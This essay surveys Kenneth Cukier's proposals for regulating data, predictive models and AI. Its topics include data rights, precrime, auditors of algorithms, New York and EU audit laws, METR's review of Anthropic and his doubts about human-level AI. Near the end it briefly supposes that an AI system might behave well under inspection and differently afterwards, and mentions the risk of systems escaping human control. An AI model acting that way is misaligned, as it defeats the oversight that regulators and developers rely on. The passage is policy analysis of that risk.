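# Kenneth Cukier on regulating algorithms and AI

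## Rules for personal data and prediction, 2010 to 2016

Kenneth Cukier (born 1968) is an American journalist and the deputy executive editor of *The Economist*. He covered technology and internet governance for the paper from London, was its Tokyo correspondent from 2007 to 2012 and then became its data editor, according to the biography accompanying NPR Illinois' *How Will Big Data Change The Way We Live?* (2016). He wrote his best-known book, *Big Data* (2013), with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute. The two published a short sequel on education in 2014 and later wrote *Framers* (2021), on mental models and the limits of artificial intelligence, with Francis de Véricourt.

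Big data, as Cukier uses the term, means drawing predictions from very large data sets by statistical correlation, often without knowing what causes what. *The Rise of Big Data*, his 2013 essay with Mayer-Schönberger for *Foreign Affairs*, gives the example of fire prevention in New York. The city received 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings and had 200 inspectors. Analysts in the mayor's office listed all 900,000 buildings, added records from 19 agencies (tax liens, ambulance visits, rodent complaints) and compared the result with five years of data on fires. One odd finding was that buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had fewer severe fires. With the resulting ranking of buildings, the share of inspections that led to vacate orders rose from 13% to 70%. Most of Cukier's proposals for regulating data concern either the reuse of records collected for other purposes,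 as these were, or the use of similar models to rank people.

### Six areas in 2010

Cukier made his first set of proposals in *Data, data everywhere* (Cukier, 2010), a special report in *The Economist* of February 2010. In a two-page section headed "New rules for big data", he argued that much of the law had become archaic because privacy statutes predated networks and document-retention rules were written for paper. He wrote that new principles would have to cover privacy, security, retention, processing, ownership and the integrity of information.

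Cukier wanted to give people more control over their personal data. They could have a right to see what an organisation holds about them, correct it, and learn how the organisation uses it and with whom it shares it. He wrote that existing rules already aimed to do this but fell short because of technical difficulties "which the industry likes to exaggerate". Firms were spending a great deal on collecting data, he argued, and could spend a small part of that money on this instead.

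Good security is invisible, so firms neglect it. Cukier's remedy was disclosure, on the model of a Californian law of 2003 that made companies tell people when a breach had compromised their personal information. Regulators could also require large companies to undergo an annual security audit by an accredited third party, much like a financial audit. The findings would stay confidential, though regulators could see them if problems arose, and insurers might make the audit a condition of cover. (*The Economist*'s unsigned leader, printed with the report, asked for a public grade as well.)

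Retention is the only one of these topics on which Cukier made a forecast but no proposal. The rule at the time was to keep data no longer than necessary. Mayer-Schönberger, later his co-author, had just argued in *Delete* for digital files with expiry dates. Cukier reported the idea but predicted that governments would be more likely to require companies to keep all their data, and keep it accurate, than to delete it.

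Data processing raised the problem of proxies. An American bank is not allowed to refuse a loan because of the applicant's race, but a model might use the education of the applicant's mother, which correlates strongly with race. In response, Cukier proposed a new principle about predictions, and he returned to it for years.

For ownership, he suggested a presumption that the trail a person leaves online, from search clicks to book purchases, belongs to that person rather than to the firm that recorded it. People could then take their data elsewhere. This "data portability" would stimulate competition, as phone-number portability had among mobile operators, and might reduce the need for antitrust enforcement. Integrity, the last area, covered censorship, hacking and network neutrality. Governments could define best practice for information flows, as they do for food labels, and the World Trade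 Organisation might be suited to keeping digital goods and services moving. He said this would be neither quick nor easy, and he did not explain how trade officials would judge censorship cases.

The proposals on privacy, security and ownership are meant to work the same way. People get more information, along with rights over their own records, and firms that handle data well then win customers from firms that do not. This works only if people can follow what is happening to their data.

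### From consent to accountability for use

By 2013 Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger had largely given up on that condition. Data protection in most countries rested on notice and consent, in which an organisation tells a person what it will collect and why, and the person agrees. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier took questions about their book's alternative at the London institute Chatham House in March 2013 (*Tackling Global Problems with Big Data*, 2013). Mayer-Schönberger described it as a switch from consent when data is collected to accountability, "and dare I say, liability", of data users when the data is used.

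He set out the reasoning step by step in an interview for Big Think. Much of the value of data lies in second and third uses. At the moment of collection nobody knows what those will be, so the organisation cannot describe them, and the person has nothing to consent to. Under his scheme an organisation could reuse data without going back to ask. Before each reuse it would have to assess the risk to individuals and put safeguards in place. If it did either badly it would be legally liable, with fines and perhaps criminal prosecution to follow. (The book added a profession of "algorithmists" to review the models themselves.)

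Cukier himself mostly argued for keeping data. In *Big Data and the Future of Business*, he described a drug study that Microsoft Research and several American universities published in 2013. The researchers checked 82 million search queries from 2010 for symptoms of high blood sugar. Among people who had searched for neither of two common drugs, an antidepressant and a cholesterol pill, fewer than 1% had looked up the symptoms. The figures were 4% and 5% for people who had searched for only one of the drugs, and 10% for people who had searched for both. The combination appeared to have a side-effect that was on no label. Under OECD privacy guidelines, organisations should discard data once it has served its primary purpose. If Microsoft had done so, the finding would have been lost. Cukier concluded that one ought to save data forever, and that the field needed rules that were "new, better,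 and different", but he did not say what they should contain. Mayer-Schönberger, the lawyer of the pair, supplied the detail on how accountability would work.

Cukier's abstract for a talk, *The New Ethics Of Big Data*, went further and called the use of data a moral imperative, since "over-bearing rules" in healthcare and humanitarian crises block its benefits. This position is quite different from that of the 2010 report, which included rights for individuals and a complaint about industry excuses.

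The best evidence against regulating use alone comes from American credit reporting, which has worked roughly that way since 1970. Hoofnagle (2013), in *How the Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulates Big Data*, pointed out that the Act lists the permissible uses of a consumer's file and forbids all others. That is stricter than the big-data proposals, which would leave analysis unrestricted and limit only some of the decisions based on it. The results were still poor. A study with the Federal Trade Commission examined almost 3,000 reports on 1,000 consumers and found material errors affecting 26% of the consumers; for 5%, correcting the errors meant cheaper credit. In 2000 the commission sued all three big bureaus for not answering their phones, after more than a million calls to two of them had gone unanswered. Equifax sold data that ended up with firms marketing to people in financial distress.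 Trans Union sold files for marketing lists and, when the commission objected, claimed a constitutional right to do so.

Hoofnagle was answering a World Economic Forum report and cited *Big Data* only for its tolerance of "messy" records, but his evidence bears directly on the book's proposal. Part of that evidence can be answered. Congress had shielded the credit bureaus from defamation suits in return for compliance, whereas Mayer-Schönberger wanted more liability. People also don't choose their credit bureau, so the bureaus have little to lose by treating them badly. Trans Union's conduct is harder to explain away. The company lost in court, but a firm that already holds the data has every reason to keep contesting the limits on its use. In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, Schneier (2014) called the movement a lobbying effort by American business and guessed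 that companies were counting on slowly loosening the use rules once they had the data. Microsoft sponsored the 2012 discussions described in the abstract of *Notice and Consent in a World of Big Data* (Cate and Mayer-Schönberger, 2013).

Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, objected in *So Glad You Didn't Say That!* that the company would end up deciding which later uses were acceptable, that redress would come only after the harm, and that offices like hers were already stretched to the limit. She also argued that privacy and reuse conflict less sharply than Mayer-Schönberger claimed, because engineers can strip or blur identities before analysis. This weakens the drug example, because the researchers needed to know that the same person had typed several queries, but not who that person was.

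Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger had faced an early form of these objections at Chatham House. The chair, the computer scientist Angela Sasse, told them that big data users were then lobbying Brussels to water down its draft privacy law. Mayer-Schönberger replied that he endorsed the draft but thought it stuck in a "small data mindset", and that without strict safeguards imposed by government "our privacy will be compromised". In return for those safeguards, data users would be free to reuse data. Cukier was more combative. He saw nothing wrong on its face with firms wanting simpler laws. He also complained, without giving figures, that search engines were indexing European cookie notices before the news, so news sites lost traffic and nobody felt safer. Sasse said she could show him a paper finding that citizens wanted the notices.

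In the same session he applied the idea to surveillance, suggesting as a thought experiment that a state might capture vast amounts of information in return for "very toothsome, muscular safeguards", with ruined careers for officials who misused it. He was speaking ten weeks before Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency. Just before the thought experiment, Cukier had called the agency's use of its data a black box. That secrecy is a problem for the idea, because outsiders cannot punish misuse they cannot see, so accountability for use needs somebody with inside access.

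### Predictions and free will

Antitrust law depends on measuring a market. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger asked how governments should apply it to data, "a market that is hard to define" and that keeps changing form, but they left the question open. At Chatham House, Cukier said that concentration did not much worry him yet and that it would be "far too early" for a rule forcing companies to share data. The EU has since adopted a limited rule of this kind in its Data Act. Since September 2025, the Act has required manufacturers of connected products to pass usage data to third parties when the user asks.

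The two authors were more alarmed about governments. They wrote that big data widens the gap in power between the state and the people, and could lead to "big-data authoritarianism". They also warned of over-confidence, citing Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Vietnam war, who fixated on a body count that was often inaccurate and revealed little about the conflict. But their main fear was that a state might act against people for things they had not done.

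In 2010, Cukier asked what would happen if computers that can predict a person's susceptibility to disease could also predict a predisposition to crime. He suggested the principle that nobody should use people's data to treat them worse because of "something that might or might not happen", and wrote that "the individual must be regarded as a free agent." He compared this principle to the rule of national statistical offices that survey answers may not be used to deport illegal immigrants, a rule governments had not always respected.

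Read literally, the principle forbids a great deal, including lenders' daily use of credit scores against people, because a credit score predicts something that might not happen. A page later in the same report, Cukier wrote approvingly that credit scores make lending less subjective than when a bank manager decides, but he did not reconcile the two passages.

By 2013 the principle applied only to punishment. Harvard's *Big Data* (2013), the announcement of Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's talk at Harvard Law School that March, described penalties imposed before any infraction as a "new harm", separate from the loss of privacy. In *Foreign Affairs* they illustrated it with *Minority Report*, the 2002 film in which a "Precrime" unit arrests people whom clairvoyants have identified as future criminals. They also cited a Department of Homeland Security project, begun in 2007, to spot potential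 terrorists from vital signs and body language, and software that police in Los Angeles, Memphis and other cities used to predict where and when crimes would occur. That software did not yet name individuals, but they thought things were heading that way.

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger then considered a harder case, in which social workers could predict with 95% accuracy which teenage girls would become pregnant or which boys would drop out of school. They asked whether the social workers would be remiss if they failed to help. They granted that intervening sounded tempting but still objected. They argued that even help could amount to a penalty, because it might stigmatise the person, and that a penalty before the act destroys "the sanctity of free will".

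This argument would hold even if the model were never wrong, which makes it strong but also hard to accept in full. The same essay praises a Canadian system that tracks 16 vital signs in premature babies and warns of infection before symptoms appear. There, too, someone intervenes because of a prediction. The difference must be that leaving school is at least partly a choice, while an infection is not. But a pupil can still leave school after a tutor visits, so offering help takes away no choice. The remaining objection is stigma, which would depend on how the school offers the help.

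A more ordinary objection to such systems is that they make mistakes, which the book discusses only briefly. If one girl in twenty would become pregnant, and a model was right about 95% of those who would and 95% of those who would not, half the girls it flagged would be false alarms. The training data may also be skewed. Oram (2013), in *Looking ahead to a world of data-dominated decisions*, a largely favourable review of the book, observed that American police had targeted black and Hispanic people disproportionately for generations. A model trained on arrest records would send officers back to the same people, and the new arrests would seem to confirm its predictions.

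Cukier continued to emphasize free will. In the NPR Illinois segment of September 2016, which NPR had built around his 2014 TED talk, he said that privacy had been the central challenge of the small-data era, and that the challenge now would be "safeguarding free will, moral choice, human volition, human agency". The idea was at least three years old by then.

### What the European Union enacted

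Several of the 2010 proposals now have counterparts in European law, though nothing suggests that Cukier influenced it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds on them, along with its purposes and recipients, and Article 16 entitles them to have errors corrected. These rights nearly match his privacy proposal, but Europeans had held versions of both since a 1995 directive. The right to data portability, in Article 20, was newer. It covers only data that people provided themselves and that the organisation processes by automated means under consent or a contract, so it is narrower than his presumption that the whole data trail belongs to the person who left it. The legal scholar Bambauer describes European law as treating data as belonging to the people they describe, but consent is only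 one of six legal grounds on which an organisation may process personal data.

Organisations must also report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours, and tell the people affected when the risk to them is high. The GDPR has no general requirement for annual outside audits.

The EU adopted half of the 2013 argument. Organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply, must assess the impact of high-risk processing before they begin, and face fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. These requirements resemble the regime Mayer-Schönberger described, but legislators added them to the older rules, which he had wanted to replace. An organisation must still state a specific purpose when it collects data and may not keep identifiable records longer than that purpose requires, with exceptions for research and statistics. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts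 of the regulation. Organisations could refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. They would have to report only high-risk breaches, and would have 96 hours to do so.

The EU's AI Act is the closest match to the free-agent principle. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. The preamble bases this ban on the presumption of innocence and says people should be judged on their actual behaviour, which is close to what Cukier wrote in 2010. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, but not this ban.

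The ban is much narrower than his principle. Because of the word "solely", police may still use a model to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban generally doesn't cover credit scores or software that forecasts burglaries by street. It also doesn't cover the hard case from *Foreign Affairs*, since neither teenage pregnancy nor dropping out of school is a crime.

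## The 2013 proposal for auditors of algorithms

A ban on predicting crime would not cover the statistical models that banks, hospitals and employers use to rank people, and a person with a bad score will want to know why. In *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences*, an extract from their 2013 book, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier expected such reasons to become harder to find. When an autopilot pitches a plane upwards for no obvious reason, engineers can examine the code to find out why. But Google Translate draws on billions of translated pages to decide whether to translate the English word "light" as *lumière* or *léger*, so nobody can trace a particular choice.

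Their clearest illustration concerns manholes in New York, which sometimes catch fire. Cynthia Rudin, a statistician, built a model for the utility Con Edison that ranked manholes for inspection. She started with 106 predictors and could explain to the managers why one site came before another. But suppose, the authors wrote, that the system had generated 601 predictors by itself, most of them with tiny weights, and that together they made the ranking more accurate. What could she then tell managers with a limited budget? They would have a better list and less reason to believe in it. The authors feared that such systems would become black boxes offering "no accountability, traceability, or confidence". (Cukier returned to results nobody can explain in 2025.)

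The number of predictors is only a rough guide to how opaque a model is. If a model just adds up 601 weighted factors, an analyst can still list the ten that counted most for a given manhole. Models become opaque when the factors interact, as they do in translation software. Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should build models they can understand, and that these often lose little or no accuracy. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier had treated opacity as necessary for accuracy and proposed a new profession to deal with it.

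### The algorithmist

Its members, whom they called "algorithmists", would be experts in computer science, mathematics and statistics who would take a vow of impartiality and confidentiality, as accountants do. An algorithmist would review the choice of data sources and analytical tools, including the model, and the interpretation of the results. In a dispute, the algorithmist would have access to the algorithm, the statistical methods and the data behind the decision.

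External algorithmists would work independently, like outside auditors. They would review predictions when a court or regulator required it, take on companies as clients, certify products such as anti-fraud systems, and advise government agencies. Internal algorithmists would be employees who vetted each analysis before it went live and served as the first point of contact for anyone who felt harmed by it, so they would have to look after outsiders' interests as well as their employer's.

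Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier gave two examples of where such auditors might have helped. One was the American no-fly list of 2004, which was so flawed that it included Senator Edward Kennedy, an error a competent reviewer could have caught. The other was Google's autocomplete feature, which people in Japan, France, Germany and Italy accused of defaming them by suggesting words such as "convict" after their names. This case is harder because the software was ranking the most common searches, as Google had designed it to do. Even if a reviewer had found the ranking accurate, the word would still have appeared next to the person's name.

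The mathematician Cathy O'Neil criticized Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's *Foreign Affairs* essay in *The rise of big data, big brother*, a May 2013 post on her blog mathbabe. She thought the essay failed to address protecting privacy and treated regulation only as a question of market dominance. She also objected to its treatment of Robert McNamara's body count as a badly chosen statistic. She wrote that choosing a measure of success is a political decision made by the person in charge, "not some quant". Though she did not discuss algorithmists, this criticism applies to them, because they are quants whose job covers the data, the tools and the interpretation, but not the choice of aim.

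O'Neil's example was hiring. A company's records might show that women left sooner and won fewer promotions than equally qualified men. A model trained on those records would favour men, and nobody would ask whether the company treated women badly. An algorithmist who tested only the model's accuracy would pass it. The review of the interpretation might catch the problem, but only if the reviewer asked what had caused the pattern. The essay had encouraged readers to stop looking for causes. O'Neil evidently saw some use in auditing, since she later founded an algorithm-auditing firm.

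Oram passed on the view of a doctor, Brigitte Piniewski, that the job was too big for one person, who would need to know enough physics and biology, for example, to recognise an absurd result. She also thought that scepticism might be inborn, and that an organisation could not leave it to one expert. A team would have the necessary knowledge but would cost more. Oram himself expected a long shortage of skilled analysts that would favour "a few large institutions with deep pockets", whereas the authors thought the skills would soon be common.

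Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier cited the ombudsmen at the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* as evidence that employees can be impartial about their employer. Newspaper ombudsmen handle readers' complaints and often criticise the paper in public. The *Post* abolished its ombudsman in the month the book came out, and the *Times* abolished its public editor in 2017. German data-protection officers have lasted better. Since the 1970s, German companies above a certain size (at the time of the book, ten or more people processing personal data) have had to appoint one. The book credited the officers' success to professional ethics and esprit de corps, but the law helps too, because the post is compulsory and a company cannot dismiss an officer for doing the job. Internal algorithmists were to have "a certain level of freedom and impartiality", but the book did not say who would guarantee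 it.

### A refused mortgage

The book only briefly mentions the applicant refused a mortgage, alongside a patient rejected for surgery and a prisoner denied parole. But it describes the rules in enough detail to work through a hypothetical case.

A bank's internal algorithmist tests a new lending model and approves it. The model later scores an applicant just below the cut-off, and the bank turns her down. She complains to the internal algorithmist, who reviews her case and upholds the decision. She then hires an external algorithmist, much as she might hire a lawyer. Because she is disputing the decision, the external algorithmist gets access to the model and the data.

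The auditor first checks the data. The applicant's file may contain somebody else's unpaid debt, and the bank's records will have a gap because the bank knows how past borrowers repaid but not how the people it rejected would have done. (O'Neil made the same general objection to the essay's slogan "N = all", arguing that the data never cover everyone and that the missing people are often the ones who matter.) The auditor then tests whether the model predicts defaults on loans it was not trained on, and whether it uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. Finally, the auditor checks how the bank interprets the score, which might estimate the chance of one missed payment within two years while the bank uses it to judge a 25-year loan.

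The algorithmist can do all this without tracing how the model reached its decision, which may be impossible. The algorithmist need only delete the mistaken debt, run the model again and see whether the applicant now clears the cut-off. If she does, she has grounds for an appeal. The algorithmist can help her put the case to the bank or testify for her in court. The judge there may appoint another algorithmist as a "court master" to advise on technical questions.

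This procedure has gaps. The authors did not say who would pay for the review, or whether a complaint would be enough to open the bank's files without a court order. And because of the vow of confidentiality, the applicant may learn the conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

Oram liked this part of the plan. He thought that people would game banks' formulas if they were published, and that it might be better to give individuals their own data and an external algorithmist to help them present "exculpatory evidence". He worried about decisions that people never hear of, which a procedure that starts with a complaint can't reach. Unlike an applicant whom a bank refuses a mortgage, a customer isn't told when a marketer decides against offering them a discount.

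### Between self-regulation and state control

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier called their approach "market-oriented" and hoped that it "may head off more intrusive forms of regulation". The profession would write its own code of conduct, as doctors and lawyers do. Tough liability rules would enforce the code by letting people sue an algorithmist who was biased, careless or indiscreet. Governments and courts could order a review, but private practitioners would carry it out. The state would therefore have a larger role than the term self-regulation implies, though no public agency would routinely examine the models. Mayer-Schönberger wanted stricter rules for personal data, which would hold data users accountable for how they used it.

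Liability is a weaker check than it looks. Courts generally judge professional negligence by what competent members of the profession do, so the algorithmists' own professional code would largely determine what counted as a bad review. The injured person would also have to discover, without access to the model, that the review was bad.

The authors' main precedent was accounting. In the early 20th century there was too much financial information for people to follow, and in their account the market responded with competing firms of specialists, whose work gave society more confidence in the economy. They left out the later history of auditing. American law has required outside audits of listed companies since the 1930s. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25m for auditing the energy company Enron and $27m for consulting and other work. After both firms collapsed, Congress set up a public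 board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies and barred these auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

External algorithmists would have the same conflict of interest. A firm could choose its own reviewer, pay for an audit, buy "expert support" from the same person and ask for a certificate at the end. An algorithmist who refused too many certificates would soon lose clients. The only safeguards the authors offered were the vow and the threat of lawsuits.

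### Compulsory audits in New York and the EU

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results online and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

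For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. So two employers can lease the same software, and only one may need an audit. An employer with a bad audit also has a reason not to post it, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on the audit could cost far more. Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse figures did not post theirs.

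The auditors also usually lacked access to the vendor's training data, because most employers lease their tools and cannot see that data themselves. The authors meant algorithmists to have that access, but they were picturing firms that run their own models. The required test is also much narrower than an algorithmist's review, since it does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose candidates at random would score close to 1.

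Public enforcement was poor as well. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, which the law firm DLA Piper summarised in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department found one problem in 32 posted audits, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. The department had not consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. These failures support a less noticed part of the 2013 proposal, that algorithmists should also advise public agencies.

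The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to decide that they are exempt, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45m monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to the relevant data and premises. Auditors may not sell the company related consulting in the 12 months before or after the audit, and their fee may not depend on the result. The company can remove confidential passages from the published report but must send regulators the complete version, which is similar to what Cukier suggested for security audits in 2010.

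Large accounting firms carried out many of the first audits, which companies published in late 2024, so the proposal's comparison with accountants turned out to be almost literal. The companies still choose and pay their auditors. The audits cover compliance with the Act, such as whether a platform has properly assessed the risks of its recommendation system, rather than individual grievances. Users can take disputes about removed posts to separate bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

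### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closer to having the access that algorithmists were meant to have. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, invited it to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That November, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the difference. The range of uncertainty was about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards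 Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations and refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, although the companies do give it free use of their models. Anthropic accepts the principle, and wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. METR also has its own version of the confidentiality vow. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with code names for unreleased models. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning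 threshold.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic left the main conclusions alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes its absence more serious, because readers cannot check whether they would have reached the same view. Redaction had mattered less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that no additional redactions were important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

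Auditors of company accounts also have agreed rules to check against, and hardly any exist for the risks of advanced AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned that people were talking about "auditing" before the science could support it. She wrote that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A code of conduct for algorithmists could not supply these methods, even if it required competence.

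In November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons' business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Mowshowitz had already suggested that the US Congress subpoena the company. Under rules like the Digital Services Act's, regulators would have received the complete report without having to ask.

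## Cukier's own remarks on AI since 2019

Cukier made his most direct remarks on regulating AI in *Ready for Robots?* (2019), his *Foreign Affairs* review of *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays by 25 contributors, including leading AI researchers. He wrote the review three years before ChatGPT appeared.

One of them, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, suggested licensing the people who operate AI systems, like pharmacists or civil engineers. He also wanted to turn the Turing test around. In the usual version, a machine passes if a human judge mistakes it for a person. In Dennett's version the judge is on trial, and nobody may put a system into production until a highly trained person can spot its flaws. Cukier called this a thought experiment, "but a clarifying one". He was sure that regulators should inspect the algorithms in self-driving cars this way, but less sure about those that choose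 YouTube videos. Rules might usefully demote Flat Earth films, he wrote, but an "algorithm commissar" who approved every line of code could start to feel like overreach. (The audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are a middle course, since they cover YouTube's recommendations but nobody approves the code.)

For models that make biased decisions about loans, jobs or prison sentences, Cukier proposed first opening them to inspection by "a competent authority". That phrase usually means a public regulator, so his position may have shifted somewhat since 2013, when he and Mayer-Schönberger wanted private algorithmists to do most of the reviewing. He did not say what should happen to a model that failed inspection.

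He thought opacity was a deeper problem than bias, because even a system's designers cannot retrace how it reached a result. He imagined a test for a fatal disease that is right 90% of the time, and an inexplicable AI system that raises this to 91%. He asked whether we would really condemn one patient in 100 to death because we could not explain how we might have saved them. Hardly anyone would refuse the system on those terms, but explanations can also make a test more accurate. If seeing the reasons let doctors catch two mistakes in every 100 cases, an explainable test would rise from 90% to 92%, above the opaque system's 91%.

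Cukier sided mostly with the sceptics on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of an adult human's cognitive abilities. He wrote that the fear of an out-of-control AGI rested on speculation as much as science, and that spending substantial resources to prevent one would be misguided. But he wanted basic safeguards built in from the start, and thought AI designers should learn from the mistake of the internet's designers, who had neglected security.

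### *Framers* and causal models

Cukier and his two co-authors set out their reasons for doubting machines in *Framers* (2021). A frame is a mental model, or simplified picture, of how some part of the world works. They argue that people use frames to understand what causes what, to imagine alternatives to what has happened (counterfactuals), and to apply constraints so that they consider only alternatives that might work. Exponential View's *The Power of Mental Modeling and the Limits of AI*, a podcast episode with Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger, gives their conclusion that AI systems lack the human capacity for imagination and decision-making because they have no causal model of the world. They therefore recommend that people frame the problems and then use AI to help carry out the solutions.

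New York's fire inspections show why causes matter. An inspector can use the link between brickwork permits and fewer severe fires without understanding it. But if the mayor wanted to prevent fires by subsidising brickwork, she couldn't learn from the correlation whether this would work. Perhaps careful owners both repair their walls and maintain their wiring, in which case the new brickwork wouldn't prevent fires. To find out, she would need a causal model or an experiment. This emphasis on causes is quite a shift from *Big Data*, which encouraged readers to worry less about them, though Cukier regards *Framers* as its sequel.

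The book came out before ChatGPT. In *Featured Interview with Kenneth Cukier*, apparently from 2024 going by the date on an extract (*What humans can do that machines can't*), Brenner asked whether people still held all three advantages over large language models. "Absolutely," Cukier replied. Language models make things up, and he took this as proof that they have no inherent sense of causation. When they do answer well, he said, it is because their training data already contain people's mental models. People then score the models' test answers in a second stage of training, and he called this "the very essence of 'constraints'".

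This reply is a large concession. If the training data contain causal knowledge and the model can use it to answer new questions, then the model has some causal knowledge, wherever it came from. People also get most of theirs second-hand, a point Cukier made in a later interview when he said it is better to hear from somebody else that red coals burn than to find out by touching them. Invented facts are weak evidence that a model lacks causal knowledge, since it can get the date of a treaty wrong and still explain correctly why a dropped glass breaks. Human scorers are also no longer the only source of constraints, because developers now train models on problems that software can mark, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

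### Human-level AI as a "crazy" idea

Cukier went further on a podcast recorded shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the episode page, London Futurists' *A defence of human uniqueness*, he thinks AGI "may be impossible" and some important jobs will stay beyond AI's reach. Co-host Calum Chace described a stronger position in a write-up. He reported that Cukier called the idea of an AI with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human "crazy" and thought it unattainable, but also that Cukier suggested AGI and superintelligence were probably fifty years away. These two statements do not fit together well, unless the second was a concession for the sake of argument, and since Chace was paraphrasing, neither is strong evidence of Cukier's view.

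Cukier gave several reasons: nobody understands how the mind works, machines can imitate existing artists but cannot invent a new kind of art, and human intelligence has a magical or spiritual side that no machine can copy. He also thought it undesirable to build a full imitation of people, because people smoke, fall in love and get confused about maths, and he said that trying would be hubris, even idolatry.

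Chace answered the first reason well. The Wright brothers flew without understanding how birds fly, and engineers built steam engines before anyone knew the laws of thermodynamics. The spiritual argument is harder to test, but it is mainly about consciousness. A system could do most paid work, or cause a disaster, without being conscious.

The evidence since then has gone against him. METR's November 2026 paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reports that public models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR estimated that it was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. These are largely software tasks, many with answers that a computer can check, so they do not cover everything an adult can do. But they do involve causes,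 because a programmer who fixes a fault has to work out what produced it and predict what a change will do.

Then, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic posted a paper on 2 December in which its model Claude settled the problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Finding a counterexample means imagining an object nobody has seen, under very strict constraints, so the claim in *Framers* that machines lack imagination was wrong. A narrower version of the book's argument still holds, because people chose the problem and judged it worth solving.

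### What his scepticism would mean for governance

If Cukier is right about machines, the dangers of AI lie mostly in what people do with it, because a system that cannot imagine alternatives cannot plan how to evade its supervisors. Governments could regulate AI one use at a time, with strict inspections for cars and medical devices and light rules for video recommendations. They would not need special powers over the companies that train the most capable models. Serious accidents would still happen. Cukier warned in 2019 that the designers of narrow systems might fail to specify what they wanted, with catastrophic results.

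If he is wrong, checks at the point of use may come too late. A system that can plan might behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards, or it might do damage inside the developer's offices before anyone sells it. Regulators would then need evidence from developers before deployment, and perhaps during training. Cukier heard this argument in January 2026, when he interviewed the computer scientist Stuart Russell at DLD, a technology conference in Munich. According to Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell wanted developers to prove that the risk of losing control of a system is below a fixed threshold. Russell said we accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a one-in-100m risk of extinction from AI. Some chief executives put the risk nearer one in ten, which is ten million times that limit. No developer can yet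 supply such a proof, so Russell's rule would stop the most advanced systems from being released. Koch does not report what Cukier thought.

### Religion and weapons

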